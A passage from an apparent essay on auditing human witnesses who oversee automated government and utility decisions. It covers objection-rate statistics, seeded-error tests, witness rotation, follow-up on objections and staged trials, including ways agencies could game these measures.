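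The witnesses spend 90 seconds on each case, or 250 hours a month, which is more than eight hours for each wrong they prevent. That could be worthwhile for an arrest but may not be for a small fine. Engineers would prevent the same number of wrongs by cutting the system's error rate from 2 to 1.7 per cent, so the agency should compare the cost of that work with the cost of the witnesses.

By the same calculation, the witnesses could prevent more wrongs without looking any harder. They would prevent 60 if every objection succeeded, but none if the agency ignored every objection, even if they noticed every mistake.

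If witnesses also object to 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct steps, they raise 98 unfounded objections along with 60 sound ones. A manager who finds that most objections are unfounded may start to dismiss them quickly, which would lower the last number in the formula.

### A month without objections

The easiest figure to collect is the objection rate, the share of witnessed cases in which the witness objects, refuses or halts the step. If none of a month's 10,000 cases draws an objection, the true rate may still be above zero, since a witness who objects on average once in 50,000 cases would usually raise no objections in a month.

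If an event has not happened in *n* independent cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no events. If witnesses raised no objections in 10,000 cases, the upper bound on their objection rate is about 0.03 per cent. If 200 of those cases were wrong, and witnesses objected only to wrong ones, the bound on their objection rate in wrong cases would be about 3 in 200, or 1.5 per cent.

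This is far below the 30 per cent that the auditor assumed. Either the witnesses almost never notice mistakes, or they notice and say nothing, or the system is much more accurate than the auditor thought. If only two of the 10,000 cases were wrong, witnesses who caught 30 per cent of mistakes would have about an even chance of reporting nothing that month.

To interpret the witnesses' silence, the auditor therefore needs an independent estimate of the error rate. The auditor could pick 300 cases at random and investigate each one thoroughly, calling the household and checking its bank records. If six are wrong, the error rate is probably between 1 and 4 per cent, and the witnesses' silence is a bad sign. If none are wrong, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. That could still mean up to 100 wrong cases a month, so the auditor would need a larger sample.

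An agency can push the objection rate up or down. To make its system look accurate, it can replace witnesses who complain, or persuade them to raise their doubts by telephone so that there is no record. It can also withdraw a case just before the witness objects. Officers in Utah withdrew about 4 per cent of their first submissions before a judge decided, and a rate based only on decisions omits these. An auditor should count withdrawn cases and ask a sample of former witnesses what they had wanted to object to.

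An agency can make its witnesses look diligent by setting them a quota of objections. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the machine too often, which rewards disagreement for its own sake. Witnesses with a quota will object to trivial errors, such as misspelt street names. The auditor should therefore check what share of the objections were justified, as well as how many there were.

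### Planting errors

A seeded error test directly measures whether the witness notices errors. The auditor plants known mistakes among the real cases and counts how many the witness catches. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, and with undercover testers who carry banned items through the checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or weapons past airport staff in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that passengers could not have guessed from watching the queues move smoothly.

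Suppose the auditor of the invented system plants 60 errors over a month and the witnesses catch six. The catch rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 5 to 20 per cent. Using these figures in the formula instead of the assumed 30 per cent gives 10 wrongs prevented a month, with a range of about 5 to 20. Preventing each wrong now takes about 25 hours of the witnesses' time instead of eight. Planting 600 errors and catching 60 would narrow the interval to between 8 and 13 per cent, but so many fakes would be hard to hide.

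A witness who objects to 10 per cent of cases at random will catch about 10 per cent of the planted errors, so the catch rate alone does not show that witnesses notice errors. The auditor has to compare it with the rate at which they object to correct cases. If witnesses object to 10 per cent of the planted errors but only 0.1 per cent of correct cases, they are noticing something, whereas equal rates give no evidence that they are.

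The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people find common errors more easily. Sixty errors in 10,000 cases is rare enough, but a training exercise in which half the cases are wrong would make witnesses seem better at noticing errors than they are. Spatola recommends testing people after repeated exposure to a system, and a witness who did well on the first day may have stopped looking by the third month.

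Nobody should suffer if the witness misses a planted error. For a witness who works from a screen, the auditor can invent a household whose meter does not exist. For a witness at the doorstep, a volunteer who has paid their bill can play the customer, with the remote switch disabled beforehand. A wrongful arrest is harder to stage safely, so tests involving physical force may have to use a simulation. Witnesses would then know that nobody is in danger and may behave differently.

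An agency could cheat by planting easy errors, such as a debt of minus $400, by warning its witnesses when a test is due, or by giving the fake cases a recognisable reference number. An outside auditor should therefore write the errors, basing them on mistakes that real people have successfully appealed, and keep the test dates secret. The errors should also cover different groups of people. Eight of London's ten false alerts concerned black people, but the police said the sample was too small to show a real imbalance. A seeded test can include enough faces from each group to find out whether officers reject false matches equally well for every group.

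Witnesses who expect planted errors have a reason to look for mistakes, which is a useful side effect of testing. But they may learn to look for the kinds of mistakes the auditor plants and overlook others, so the auditor has to keep varying the planted errors.

### Who serves, and what happens after an objection

Auditors should also count how often the same person serves, to catch stock witnesses like those in India. For the invented system, they could report the share of cases that the five busiest witnesses handled, alongside those witnesses' catch rate in seeded tests. An experienced witness may know what a faulty bill looks like, but a regular who handles a third of the cases and misses every planted error would be a concern.

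An agency can rotate 50 witnesses who all depend on it for work, which improves this figure without making the witnesses more independent. A contractor could also send the same few people under different names. The auditor needs to verify the witnesses' identities, find out who pays them, and check whether any stopped getting work after objecting.

Because an agency may resume a halted step with a new witness, auditors should follow each case for, say, 90 days after an objection and record whether the agency corrected the mistake, answered with reasons, or tried again. They should count results by household rather than by attempt, because an agency could wait for a lenient witness, as officers in Utah waited for a lenient judge. If a power company's first witness objects on Tuesday and it disconnects the household on Thursday with a second witness, its records may show one successful objection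 and one unopposed disconnection, even though the objection only delayed the disconnection by two days.

A company could also accept every trivial objection and reject the serious ones. If it corrected 45 misspelt names and ignored five medical emergencies, its success rate would appear to be 90 per cent. The auditor should therefore sort objections by the harm at stake before looking at how the company responded.

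### Introducing or removing witnesses in stages

A high catch rate does not show whether the requirement reduces wrongs overall. The agency may become more careful with a witness present, or more careless because it expects the witness to catch its mistakes. If the government introduced the requirement in stages, as Washington's police did with body cameras, comparing districts with and without witnesses would show the overall effect. A staged removal like Ohio's smart-meter waivers would also work, but only if there were local figures from before the change.

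Such a comparison needs a lot of data. Suppose that two groups of districts each handle 10,000 cases a month, that only one group has witnesses, and that witnesses reduce the number of wrong cases from 200 to 170 a month. Even if auditors could identify every wrong case, one month's results would be compatible with anything from 67 fewer wrong cases to seven more, so the comparison might miss the effect. After six months, the expected difference would be 180, with an interval from about 90 to 270. The comparison will take longer still if auditors can recheck only a sample of cases or if the districts differ much from one another.

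An agency can skew a trial of witnesses by choosing which districts get them first. If it wants to keep them, it can start where the system already works well. If it wants to get rid of them, it can start where records are out of date and blame the witnesses for the errors. Choosing the districts by lot prevents this. The agency could also define a wrongful step as one that somebody successfully appealed, then make appealing harder in the districts where it wants a better result. Auditors should decide before the trial which steps count as wrongful, and count them by rechecking a random sample instead of relying on appeals.
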